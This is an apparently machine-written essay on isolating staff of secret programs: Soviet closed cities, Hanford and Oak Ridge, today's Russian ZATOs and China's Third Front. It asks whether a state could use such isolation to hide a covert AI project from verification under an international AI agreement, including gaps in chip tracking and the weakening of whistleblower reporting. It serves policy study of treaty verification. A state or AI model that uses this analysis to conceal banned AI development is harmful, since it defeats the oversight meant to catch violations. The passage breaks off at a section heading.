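# Workforce isolation in secret technical programs, and whether it could be applied to AI engineers

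## What workforce isolation is and why states use it

Workforce isolation is the practice of cutting the staff of a secret technical program off from the people, places and information around them, so that what they know stays inside the program. States have used it mostly for nuclear weapons and other military work. A secret program needs skilled people, often many, and any of them can reveal secrets, defect to a rival state, or be missed by former colleagues.

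The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including researchers, administrators, military personnel and construction workers. That figure comes from AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an article on what a similar crash program for AI would need. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work.) The article treats people, not buildings, as the most likely source of leaks in any such project. Engineers are harder to secure than documents because they have families, fall ill, go on holiday and change jobs.

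### The five parts of an isolation regime

A workforce isolation regime is a set of rules that limits where the staff of a secret program live, whom they meet, what they know and whether they may leave. The rules come in five kinds, and a program can use some without the others.

- Closed residence: staff, often with their families, live in a town or compound that people may enter, live in or leave only with official permission. A town of this kind is a closed city. Sarov, the Soviet nuclear research center that went by the name Arzamas-16, is a well-known case.
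- Remote relocation: the state moves the work far from borders, big cities and foreign visitors. Few outsiders pass through, and a trip out takes long enough for someone to notice it.
- Compartmentalization: managers divide the program's knowledge so that each person receives only what their task requires. The rule behind it is need-to-know, under which access depends on the task and not on rank or clearance alone.
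- Exit control: staff need state permission to travel abroad, or may not go at all. It often outlasts the job. During a cooling-off period, the time after someone leaves secret work, the state still restricts their travel and new employment.
- Control of communication and identity: censors read letters, guards keep personal phones out of the building, and staff give outsiders a cover story about where they work and what they do.

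Compartmentalization limits how much any one person can reveal, on the assumption that someone eventually will reveal something. The other four measures make such a disclosure less likely.

### How isolation differs from ordinary secrecy and from prison

Many employers keep secrets without isolating their workers. A confidentiality agreement restricts what employees may disclose, but not where they live or whom they see. The employer enforces it in court, usually after the damage is done. A security clearance is an official judgement that a person is trustworthy enough to handle secrets of a given grade. Under US Department of Defense policy, a person with a clearance must still show a need to know to see a particular file.

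Special access programs, which put extra controls on unusually sensitive American military work, seem to be a form of partial isolation, with compartmentalization as the strongest element. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has sections on indoctrination briefings, polygraph (lie-detector) tests, reports of foreign travel, control of electronic devices and debriefing. Such rules extend somewhat into private life, but having to report a holiday abroad is much less restrictive than needing permission to take one, and someone who goes home each evening to a town they chose is not in closed residence.

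Workforce isolation differs from imprisonment in that the confinement is a condition of a job with a salary and sometimes privileges, whereas the state confines prisoners whether or not they are useful to it. In practice the two have overlapped. Gulag prisoners built many of the Soviet Union's closed science towns, where salaried specialists then lived, and a specialist who may not resign, move house or travel has much in common with a detainee. The practical test is whether a person can leave the program, and on what terms.

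### Hiding the content and hiding the existence

States isolate staff for two purposes that call for different measures. Content secrecy protects a program's information when outsiders know the program exists. The United States' nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, are publicly known, but their weapon designs are secret. Existence secrecy hides the program itself. A state running a program banned by treaty needs existence secrecy, because revealing the program would reveal the violation.

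Pozen (2010) draws a closely related distinction in legal theory. In *Deep Secrecy*, he calls a government secret shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding something, and deep when a small group of officials conceals even the secret's existence. He takes the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who used them for disputes between private parties. Pozen argues that, for state secrets, the terms mark the ends of a continuum. A secret's place on it depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

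American programs fall at several points on that continuum. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials may admit that an "acknowledged" special access program exists, but the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is classified. Officials must notify Congress of both kinds. A "waived" program is exempt from the normal notification, and only eight senior members of the defense committees may learn of it.

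Measures that protect the content of a secret program can reveal that the program exists. A guarded fence protects the work inside a known weapons laboratory even if foreign satellites photograph it, but a fence around a site whose existence is secret is evidence of that site. A new town in the desert, or a group of specialists who all stop answering their mail in the same spring, is also evidence of a secret program.

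Compartmentalization has a subtler version of the same problem. It protects technical content, such as a weapon design, because the content is a large body of knowledge and one person's fragment is of limited use to a rival. But a program's existence is a single fact that one worker can know in full. An electrician who has never seen the code can reveal it if he knows of a hall full of AI chips at an address the government never declared. Dividing the work helps hide the program's existence only if the staff misunderstand what the work is for.

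The two kinds of secrecy also fail differently. Content tends to leak in pieces, and a state can often tolerate a partial loss. A program's existence can stop being secret with the first disclosure that outsiders believe. One unsupported claim may not convince anyone, though, because governments deny rumors all the time and many rumors are false.

### What an AI agreement might forbid

An international agreement to limit AI development would create a new reason for existence secrecy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such an agreement. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, want to halt progress toward superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until someone can show how to build it safely.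 Developers make a modern AI model by training it, which means running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, usually thousands of them in a data center. The common measure of training is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about 4 × 10^24, so companies had already exceeded the ceiling by 2025. The draft would also prohibit clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Sixteen such chips would need roughly five years to reach 10^24 FLOP if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a violator who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger hidden site and people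 to run it. The draft also restricts some research, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips.

No agreement between states to limit AI development is in force, so a covert AI project, meaning AI development that a state hides from the other parties to such an agreement, is hypothetical for now. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that its subjects include methods for testing advanced models and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, neither of which limits what a state may build. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has since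 declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. (SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI.)

### Why a violator would worry about staff

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a state could violate such an agreement. It could build an unauthorized data center, or it could carry out an unauthorized training run, possibly in a facility that inspectors already know about. Hiding a data center requires the state to conceal the site and everyone who works there, while hiding a training run in a declared facility requires staff with public jobs to conceal part of their work.

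Most thinking about how to catch violators begins with hardware, because only a handful of companies make the chips and large data centers draw a lot of power. But tracking hardware leaves gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. It also finds that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

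Research is harder still to see. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced around half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. For work on such a scale, the people doing it are nearly the only thing left to detect. (Ideas that look good in small experiments often disappoint in large ones, so a serious project would need more chips eventually.)

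Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development, the work that pushes the limits of AI capability, at only thousands or tens of thousands. In a field that small, an absence is easier to notice. A hidden site also needs workers other than researchers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies hands-on maintenance during large training runs as the main obstacle to hiding a data center under the sea. On land, technicians would have to come and go to do the same maintenance. Wasil and colleagues count contractors and local residents, along with employees, among the people who might report a site.

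Proposals for AI agreements include personnel-based verification, which means checking compliance through whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence on people. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work for a wide range of claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a violator might retaliate against whistleblowers, or block and alter their messages. An isolation regime would block communication for the whole workforce, before anyone had decided to report anything.

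Human staff may matter less over time. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and these systems have no families to be isolated from. This would shrink the human staff but would not necessarily eliminate it, since people would still have to repair the machines and decide what to use them for.

### How to measure what isolation costs

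Isolation also does something to the people inside it, and a program pays for that in morale, productivity and retention.

Morale is how staff feel about their work and the life that comes with it. Surveys measure it most directly, but secret programs seldom publish any, and staff who suspect that the security office reads their answers will hold back criticism. The alternatives are complaints, transfer requests, and signs of distress such as heavy drinking, illness and family breakdown. All of these need careful interpretation. A rise in complaints, for example, can mean that conditions got worse or that people became less afraid to complain.

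Productivity here means output per person, delays against the plan, and errors that someone has to find and fix. Isolation's effect on it is hard to measure because secret programs tend to get first call on money, equipment and talent, so whether a bomb is finished or late is weak evidence of whether isolation helped or hurt. A fair test would compare isolated staff with similar people doing similar work on a similar budget without the isolation. Isolation could even raise productivity for a while, since people who live next to the laboratory and have nowhere else to go may work very long hours.

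Retention is the share of staff who stay over a stated period, by choice or because they cannot leave. The usual measure is turnover, the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number of staff. This category also includes emigration by former staff and recruitment, which is measured by how many candidates refuse, how long posts stay empty, and how much extra pay it takes to fill them. Recruitment is often a better measure of willingness to work in the program, because candidates who have not yet joined may still be free to refuse.

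Low turnover does not show that staff are satisfied if they are not free to leave. Suppose an isolated laboratory has 1,000 staff, 300 of whom want to leave, and the authorities let one in ten of those go. Its turnover is 3 percent. An open laboratory of the same size, where 80 people want to leave and all of them do, has turnover of 8 percent. The isolated laboratory looks far more stable, although nearly four times as many of its staff want to leave. Refused applications to leave are better evidence, as is what staff do once the restrictions lift, though many departures at that point can have other causes, such as a collapse in pay. People who cannot quit can also work less, which lowers productivity without affecting the retention figures.

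## Closed cities in the Soviet Union and the United States

The Soviet nuclear towns used all five kinds of isolation rule at once, and in their first years most of the staff could not leave. They are useful evidence on the drawbacks of isolation because the state later dismantled parts of the arrangement at different times. Officials loosened the exit rules in the 1950s and the state stopped paying for the privileges in the 1990s, but most of the fences stayed up. In 1992 Russia gave such places a legal status as closed administrative-territorial formations (ZATOs, from the Russian initials). The category then covered 47 settlements with about 1.5 million people, according to the Russian bulletin *Архипелаг «ЗАТО»* (1997). The atomic ministry ran ten of them and the defence ministry ran the rest.

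### How a Soviet nuclear town worked

Soviet planners wanted the first nuclear towns far from land borders and from the European part of the country, where enemy bombers could reach them more easily. They also looked for stable ground and a large water supply, according to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*, a popular history article.

Ozersk, in the southern Urals, fits this description well. It housed the workers of the Mayak plant, which made plutonium for bombs, and was called Chelyabinsk-40 and later Chelyabinsk-65. The secret police general in charge ordered construction to begin at a remote crossing of two footpaths in the woods. Gulag prisoners first built a construction camp, then a road, then living quarters. Sarov was an exception, since it was already a provincial town, about 250 miles from Moscow, that had grown up around a monastery. The physicists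 Igor Kurchatov and Yuli Khariton chose it for the laboratory that would design the first Soviet bomb. The laboratory dates from April 1946, and by 1948 the town was completely cut off.

Each code name combined the name of a real city, which could be hundreds of kilometers away, with a post office box number that was supposed to mean nothing. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) says that Sarov was first called Arzamas-60 because it was 60 kilometers from Arzamas, and that officials changed the number to 16 because they worried it gave away the location. Mapmakers left the closed cities off maps, and the census omitted Sarov's residents. Identity papers listed the nearest regional center as the holder's home, so a child born in Ozersk had a birth certificate from Chelyabinsk.

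A fence with guards and checkpoints surrounded each town. Only people who worked there and close relatives of residents could enter, and they needed a pass. Leaving was harder. In the early years the authorities took away specialists' passports and let them leave only for emergencies, such as the death of a close relative, urgent medical treatment or a natural disaster. Applicants had to document the emergency, state their route and sign a secrecy pledge, and officials then gave them a cover story to use outside the town.

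Gateway to Russia dates the first relaxation to 1954, when permission to leave became easier to get, and the second to 1957, when residents received long-term passes. These passes allowed one trip a week at first, and anyone who came back late could lose theirs for three months. The article cites no documents for either change. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, a history of how the closed cities began, indirectly supports the earlier date by citing a decree of 17 March 1954 that gave several nuclear settlements, including Ozersk, the legal status of towns. A change in legal status a year after Stalin's death is consistent with a general loosening, but it is not direct evidence that the rules on leaving changed. Only the popular account supports the 1957 date.

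Residents did travel outside their cities, at least by the later Soviet decades. The museum's statement that many never left probably describes a habit more than a rule. Nadezhda Kutepova, an activist who grew up in Ozersk in the 1970s and 1980s, spent every summer outside the city with her grandmother. Her parents told her never to say where she was from, and to end the conversation if anyone asked.

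Vetting began with the builders. Orders at Ozersk barred political prisoners, prisoners of war, serious criminals, Germans, Ukrainians and Balts from construction work, although the camps did not follow the orders strictly. The exclusions show whom the secret police considered disloyal and how hard it was to find enough labor without those people.

Siddiqi's main argument is that the closed cities took over methods from the Gulag, above all physical isolation and disguising places with false names. He cites an April 1948 order to Ozersk on a new way of addressing private and official mail, and an Interior Ministry order from that May giving cover names to its special camps. The resemblance is limited to technique, though, since many residents of the nuclear towns had a family apartment and some pride in the work.

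### What the state gave in exchange

Residents accepted the restrictions, so far as they had a choice, in return for a better life than other Soviet citizens. In their introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal list higher pay, generally free housing, and a much wider choice of food and consumer goods at reasonable prices. They credit these benefits with attracting top graduates from the country's best universities. Gateway to Russia reports a pay supplement of 15 to 20 percent, better health care, and low crime.

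The wage supplement sounds modest and was probably the least important benefit, because higher wages were of little use when shops were empty. In the late 1980s, when people elsewhere stood in enormous lines for food, one family moved to Krasnoyarsk-26, a plutonium town in Siberia, and found overflowing shelves. At one point, residents of Ozersk owned two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average citizen elsewhere.

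Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Arzamas-16, remembered that the scientists there "lived very well". He said leading researchers drew very large salaries for the time and their families lacked nothing. He also called the network of nuclear sites a "white archipelago", so he evidently saw its resemblance to the Gulag. His testimony is credible for senior designers like himself, who were building a weapon that Stalin badly wanted.

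Ozersk, by contrast, lacked basic infrastructure in the same years and had high rates of alcoholism. Conditions did not improve until after 1953, at about the time the exit rules relaxed. Architects then brought apartments, shops and cinemas, and nuclear workers got a five-day week and their own resorts. Living conditions had been worst when confinement was tightest, so the fence and the lack of passports did more than privileges to keep workers there at first.

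Residents also accepted a health risk in this exchange that they could not properly assess. The Mayak plant dumped nuclear waste into the Techa River, which caused a health crisis in Ozersk and in the villages downstream. Workers could compare the shops in Ozersk with those in Chelyabinsk, but they could not sensibly weigh such benefits against the hazard when secrecy rules forbade even the words "plutonium" and "uranium". Residents did have a higher life expectancy than the national average, but the authorities had selected them and gave them better food and doctors than almost anyone else in the country. They might have lived longer still without the radiation.

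In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown compares Ozersk with Richland, the town for operators of the American plutonium plant at Hanford. She argues that residents of both gave up civil rights and control over their own bodies in return for rights as consumers. Permanent employees got the apartments, while prisoners, soldiers and temporary laborers did much of the dirtiest work without them. Villagers on the Techa were exposed to the waste and got none of the benefits. Altshuler's memory may be accurate, but it describes only the most privileged people in this system.

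Even so, residents of closed cities often wanted them to stay closed. The museum, drawing on Brown, reports that residents of Ozersk voted against opening the town in 1989 and 1999, and that half of the nuclear scientists said they would refuse to stay if it opened. The state had cut back the town's privileges long before 1999, so the voters must have valued something else, most likely protection from the crime and disorder of Russia in that decade. One former resident recalled his shock at seeing a beggar for the first time, at age six, on a trip to another city. People who hated the closed life were presumably more likely to have left before the 1999 vote, which would bias the result toward keeping the town closed.

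### What happened when the money stopped

The ten nuclear towns had roughly 600,000 residents and workers at the end of the Soviet period, according to Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*. Widener's *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty* (2001) puts the figure at 760,000. After 1991 the towns remained fenced, but residents largely lost the compensation for living there. Town budgets shrank to a fraction of their former size. Nuclear specialists waited months for small wages, and by the middle of the decade they were repeatedly going on strike over back pay. Widener found residents relying on their gardens for food because the shops were often bare.

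Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist of migration, measured the effect for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. His team surveyed staff in five of the nuclear towns (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and at three missile enterprises (in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev). Ozersk was not in the sample. The team asked about pay, living standards, second jobs, emigration and moves into private business.

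In the nuclear towns, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month. Among the experts, 58 percent had taken second jobs for the money, and 89 percent said living conditions had declined since 1992. Yet Tikhonov found that only 14 percent wanted to work outside Russia. Six percent were interested in moving to "any place at all". One respondent said it made no difference as long as he was paid, since he would be working and not robbing or killing.

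The missile enterprises stood in or near open cities, and their staff lived under fewer restrictions. These staff had suffered less, with 28 percent holding second jobs and 67 percent reporting economic decline, but more of them wanted to leave. A quarter said they would like to emigrate, and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex.

Closure may have made people in the nuclear towns more loyal, or at least less likely to leave, but other factors could also explain their answers. Asking people whether they want to work abroad is different from asking whether they want to emigrate, and going abroad was a more familiar idea in Korolev, a suburb of Moscow. Nuclear weapon designers also had fewer lawful foreign employers to choose from and more reason to be careful about what they told a surveyor. The survey is much better evidence of hardship, which people had little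 reason to hide, than of intentions.

Actual departures are even less certain. Pikayev and Wolfsthal knew of one attempt by a large group, in 1992, when the authorities took missile experts from Miass off a plane bound for North Korea. The two writers had no concrete evidence of further emigration. But in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), published some months after the Carnegie study, Pikayev said that many scientists had left the closed cities, fortunately for the West. The statements are compatible if the study's introduction covered only departures to states that wanted weapons. In either case, the feared mass sale of expertise does not appear to have happened, even though the state paid and guarded its specialists poorly for several years.

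The more ordinary loss was of young people. In a 1999 report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Oleg Bukharin warned that Russia could lose continuity in its weapons expertise because older staff were retiring, young specialists were steadily leaving and there were too few good new hires. He also thought the weapons complex was too large and needed big cuts. Departures were therefore part of the solution, but they included young specialists the complex needed to keep.

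Obninsk, a nuclear research center 60 miles south of Moscow, helps to separate the effects of closure from those of pay. The town was once closed but was open by the 1990s. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that its active scientific workforce fell by 23 percent, mainly because younger researchers tired of low pay and went into business. Young newcomers kept arriving during this time, so an open town with low pay could lose its scientists while keeping its population. Obninsk's crime rate also rose by more than 50 percent from 1994, which may make the 1999 vote in Ozersk easier to understand.

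### Why the survival of skills does not vindicate the fence

Soviet science towns have done well in the long run, which might be taken as a point in favor of isolation. Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022), in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, studied Russia's "science cities", a group of research towns that overlaps with the closed cities but includes open ones such as Obninsk. They matched each science city with ordinary localities that had resembled it when the state founded it, then compared the two groups in present-day Russia. According to a 2020 draft of the study, they also chose matches that had been developing similarly beforehand.

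The study's design relies on the fact that officials chose sites largely for military and political reasons, so a town that became a science city was not necessarily about to flourish anyway. If the matching works, the ordinary localities show roughly what would have happened to the science cities without the program.

The science cities did better on every outcome in the published summary. They are more innovative and productive, have more highly skilled workers and pay them better. This advantage survived the massive cuts in state support for research after the Soviet collapse, and Schweiger and colleagues rule out continued differences in public spending as the explanation. They attribute it to persistence (skilled people and their children stay) and agglomeration (skilled people and firms tend to become more productive when they are near each other).

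None of this evidence isolates the effect of closure. Science cities received laboratories, housing, money and some of the country's best graduates, while the ordinary towns in the comparison received none of these. If a closed city outperforms an ordinary provincial town, the laboratory is enough to explain the difference. Some science cities were open, so a fair comparison would be between those and the closed ones.

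Agglomeration, the proposed mechanism, seems, if anything, to count against closing a town, because it depends on people moving between employers and on new firms starting up nearby, and closed towns are poor at both. For over twenty years, small business has grown more slowly in most of the nuclear towns than in the regions around them, according to *Современное состояние и возможности развития закрытых городов атомной промышленности* (Файков and Байдаров, 2021), a Russian study of the ten towns. Файков and Байдаров work at Sarov's weapons laboratory and at Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that runs the towns' main plants, so they have no obvious motive to disparage the towns. They attribute the slow growth mainly to a lack of organizers and qualified staff, because employees of the nuclear plants see no point in moving to a private firm.

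### Hanford and Oak Ridge, where workers could quit

The American wartime sites are a better test of the effects of closure, because they had fences, badges and remote locations but could not keep civilians who wanted to leave. Hanford, in the desert of Washington State, made plutonium. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium and grew from farmland into a guarded town of about 75,000 people. Recruiters for both sites could not tell applicants what the work was for.

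Workers left in large numbers. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, hired about 94,000 people to maintain a construction force that peaked at about 45,000 in the summer of 1944. Turnover was also high across the Manhattan Project as a whole. By common estimates, at least half a million people worked on it at some point, about four times its peak workforce.

Living conditions explain much of the turnover. Hanford's builders lived in trailers or in barracks that separated men and women, including married couples. Workers called the dust storms "termination winds" because so many people quit after one. The managers' remedies were much like the later Soviet ones. DuPont paid well by the standards of the time, served huge meals, and built a beer hall and an auditorium for dances and visiting bands. At Oak Ridge the Army provided family houses, schools, cinemas and sports leagues. Recruiters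 also kept bringing in new workers.

Isolation does not explain every departure. Construction crews turn over quickly because each trade leaves when its part is finished. War industries were short of labor, so a carpenter who disliked Hanford could find work elsewhere within days. But federal rules made it harder to leave an essential war job without a release, and a young man who quit might lose his draft exemption. The figures also cover builders more than scientists, who had other reasons to stay.

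At both Hanford and Ozersk, the state put workers in a bad camp in a remote place and told them very little. Hanford's workers could quit, so their discontent showed up as measurable turnover. The Soviet Union suppressed turnover by taking away passports, and the discontent led to drinking and other behavior that no personnel office recorded. Letting workers leave also weakened secrecy, because each worker who quit Hanford went home knowing that something enormous was going on there, and the replacement soon knew it too. The Army could tolerate this because its main secret was how to make a bomb, which the builders did not know, but a program that depended on keeping its existence secret could hardly do so.

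The American towns, including Oak Ridge in 1949, opened to the public after the war, and the laboratories kept operating. Many employees of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos now live 60 kilometers away in Santa Fe, and some commute from Albuquerque, 160 kilometers away. The work is still secret, but staff no longer have to live in a closed town.

### Russia's closed towns today

Russia, by contrast, kept its towns closed. It had 38 ZATOs at the start of 2021, ten of them nuclear, and still requires even Russian visitors to apply for a permit and give a reason. The total has risen and fallen since the 1990s, but Siddiqi attributes this to administrative definitions rather than events in the towns. Residents may now move away, although people who hold state secrets face separate travel limits. Because residents can leave, the towns have become something like Hanford, a restricted place that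 has to compete for workers.

They have competed with mixed success. The table shows population change from 2004 to 2020 in the ten nuclear towns and in open cities of the same regions, based on figures Файков and Байдаров compiled.

| Region | Closed nuclear towns | Regional capital | Other open towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nizhny Novgorod | Sarov +9.1% | Nizhny Novgorod −2.0% | Dzerzhinsk −11.2%, Arzamas −4.0% |
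| Penza | Zarechny +4.6% | Penza +1.0% | Kuznetsk −12.6% |
| Chelyabinsk | Snezhinsk +2.4%, Trekhgorny −5.2%, Ozersk −14.4% | Chelyabinsk +11.7% | Zlatoust −14.9%, Troitsk −12.5% |
| Sverdlovsk | Lesnoy −7.5%, Novouralsk −15.5% | Yekaterinburg +14.4% | Pervouralsk −8.1%, Serov −4.0% |
| Krasnoyarsk | Zheleznogorsk −11.9%, Zelenogorsk −11.2% | Krasnoyarsk +19.8% | Achinsk −9.7%, Kansk −13.0% |
| Tomsk | Seversk −11.0% | Tomsk +22.4% | not given |

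All ten towns have a fence, and their fortunes differ by almost 25 percentage points, so the fence is unlikely to be what decides them. Most of the open towns of the second rank shrank as well. The state of the main employer seems to explain more. Sarov and Snezhinsk, the homes of the two weapon design laboratories, both grew, with roughly 21,000 and 10,000 people on the laboratories' staffs. In Seversk, Novouralsk and Zelenogorsk, Rosatom's restructuring cut the main plants' staff to between a quarter and a sixth of its former size, and each town lost more than a tenth of its people. (Ozersk and Zheleznogorsk shrank about as much while their plants remained large employers, so this is not the whole story.)

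Many people also now cross the boundary for work. Between 7,000 and 18,000 qualified specialists commute every day from the three towns nearest to regional capitals to jobs in those capitals, while several thousand low-skilled workers come into each closed town from the surrounding countryside. Russia's closed cities now control who enters, but they no longer confine their workers as Ozersk did in 1950.

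Novouralsk, which enriches uranium, is the clearest example of how hard such a place is to staff. Its population fell from 95,000 to 80,000 in about fifteen years, according to *Управление атомными закрытыми административно-территориальными образованиями на основе проектного подхода* (Карачков, 2025), a dissertation on how to govern the nuclear towns. The town raises only a quarter of its own revenue. Its mayor won another term in 2026 after admitting to the local council that he had failed to stop young people leaving, Коммерсантъ reported in *Мы будем ужиматься до тех пор, пока система не будет самодостаточна*. In 2025 about 200 more people moved in than moved out, but 1,300 residents died and only 580 babies were born.

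Novouralsk has also lost its old pay premium. In 2019 its average wage was 44,700 rubles a month, compared with 41,100 for the region. By the mayor's figures for 2026, it was 92,600 rubles, 8,300 below the regional average. The mayor asked for a federal decision to bring in high wages, which would restore part of the Soviet bargain. War may be restoring high pay in other closed towns. Alice Lugen, who has written a book about the ZATOs, told Radio Kraków that every war brings their arms plants more orders and their workers higher pay, and that people there take international tension as good news.

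Residents' current views of the fence are hard to establish, partly because officials have obstructed research. When sociologists from the Russian Academy of Sciences planned a study of life in Ozersk, the security service accused them of espionage (Alimov 2004, *Researchers accused of working for the CIA*). The authorities later dropped the charges, but the study did not go ahead.

Journalists have had slightly more success. In the late 2010s, a reporter spent six weeks negotiating a pass to Lesnoy, a town that produces warheads, and had to promise to write nothing negative. The article, openDemocracy's *Behind the wire*, describes residents who were used to the fence and not much bothered by it. They liked the safe streets, where small children walked to school alone. Three of them also thought that opening the town would help its economy. A 16-year-old skater said there was nothing to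 do there and planned to study programming in Moscow. Kutepova, by then in exile after state television accused her of spying, attributed residents' attachment to the closed towns to generations of conditioning that had taught them to fear change. She also said Rosatom and the security services had their own interests in keeping the towns closed, because the state pays for the upkeep and whoever issues the passes controls the town's business.

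The passes can still cause anger. On 29 July 2026 a Communist member of the regional parliament met Zelenogorsk residents outside the checkpoint because the town had refused him entry. About 50 people came, some by bus, according to the party's account in Mail.ru's *Власти Зеленогорска отказали депутату от КПРФ в пропуске в город*. He said they complained about officials' indifference, and he did not mention anyone asking for the fence to be removed.

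## China's Third Front and relocation to remote sites

Relocation to remote sites can hold workers in place without a fence, because distance and administrative rules restrict movement much as guards and passes did in the Soviet closed cities. China moved millions of people to such sites during the Third Front, a campaign begun in 1964 to build and relocate defense and heavy industry in the country's interior.

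Household registration did the most to keep people there. From 1958 the Chinese state registered each person at one place, and officials had to approve any permanent move to a city. Grain rations depended on registration, and state employers controlled most urban jobs and housing. An engineer in Guizhou, a poor and mountainous southwestern province, could take a train to Shanghai, but without transfer papers he would have no ration, apartment or prospect of work there. Villagers lived next to many of the factories, and workers went to the local markets on their day off, so these sites were not closed cities in the Soviet sense.

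### Why the campaign began and how planners chose sites

In early 1964 China's planners were drafting a five-year plan that put food, clothing and everyday goods first. Mao Zedong rejected it. Most Chinese industry was near the eastern coast, and he feared that a few air strikes, perhaps nuclear, would leave the country unable to fight. Deng Xiaoping and other leaders wanted to begin inland construction with surveys and a few projects, because the last rushed industrial campaign, the Great Leap Forward, had ended in a famine that killed tens of millions. These leaders gave way in August 1964, when the United States bombed North Vietnam. Planners then divided the country into three "fronts", and the Third Front was deep in the interior. Construction surged again from 1969 to 1971, after border clashes with the Soviet Union.

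According to Kendall and Meyskens in *Afterlives of the Third Front*, the central government wanted key factories dispersed and hidden near mountains, and in some cases inside caves. Planners also wanted railways close by, which conflicted with the preference for hidden mountain sites. The economists Fan and Zou describe the search for a site for the Second Automobile Works, one of the largest projects, in *Industrialization from Scratch* (2017). The search team first picked a site in western Hunan, then worried that the valleys there were not steep enough. It settled on Shiyan, in the mountains of Hubei, after learning that a planned railway would pass through.

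Secrecy about individual Third Front factories seems to have been fairly loose. Steep valleys offered protection from bombers but did much less to stop workers from talking. Officials gave the factories code numbers, and staff were supposed to give relatives a post office box instead of a location. But retired workers from Base 083, an electronics complex in Guizhou, told the anthropologist Paul Kendall that these measures were superficial. One said that everybody soon learned where the factories were and what they made, and that a report about the base appeared in Japan while his factory was still under construction.

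The campaign as a whole was much better hidden. Newsreels showed single projects, such as a railway, without mentioning the larger plan. The economist Barry Naughton first came across the term "Third Front" in 1982, in a university library in Wuhan, shortly after the ban on mentioning it ended. He recalls in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* that he pieced the campaign together by copying every reference to it onto an index card. Few outsiders therefore knew that the factories belonged to one program, though millions of people knew about at least one of them. The state's control of all the newspapers made the campaign easier to hide.

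### How large it was

About four million urban workers moved to the Third Front, along with family members, and another 11 million rural residents served as temporary builders. Between 1964 and 1980, the campaign took nearly 40 percent of the national budget for capital construction. That period includes years spent finishing old projects, and Naughton's *The Third Front* dates the massive investment to between 1964 and 1971.

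Published totals for the spending are either about 20 billion or about 205 billion yuan. The larger figure must be roughly right, because China's capital construction over the period came to a little more than 500 billion yuan, and 40 percent of that is about 200 billion. Naughton also quotes a Chinese economist of the early 1980s who said China had wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front, which would be impossible if it had spent only 20 billion. The smaller total is probably a mistake in converting from *yi*, the Chinese unit of 100 million.

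### Sending the best people

The campaign's recruiting slogan was "good people and good horses go to the Third Front", and to a large extent good people did go. At the First Automobile Works in Changchun, then China's only real car factory, the best workers competed for places at the new plant in Shiyan. Naughton attributes this partly to idealism and partly to ambition, since they expected the new plant to be the best place to build a career. Some of the country's most advanced machinery went with them. He points out that counting the people and machines sent therefore understates the Third Front's cost.

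The transfers also hurt the factories that supplied the people. The Beijing Tube Factory, which made electronic components, sent about 800 workers and 300 machines to one factory in the southwest. It lost more staff and equipment to other factories, and these losses devastated its young semiconductor business. A program that gathers a country's best specialists at a remote site has to take them from elsewhere, in this case from the factories that could already make the product.

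Many of the staff had not come from big cities. A retired worker from one Base 083 factory remembered about 600 people in the early days. Half were local recruits, 200 came from two parent factories in Chengdu, and the rest were graduates or demobilized soldiers. For many local recruits the job was a step up. Some were "sent-down youth", young people from towns whom the state had sent to do farm work. Factories sent recruits to Beijing, Nanjing or Tianjin for technical training, sometimes for up to three years, and one man asked to stay in Nanjing for two more months.

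Managers vetted applicants for political background as well as skill. One construction worker came from a very poor but politically unacceptable family and lied about them to get a permanent post, so the remoteness evidently did not deter him.

### A town inside the factory

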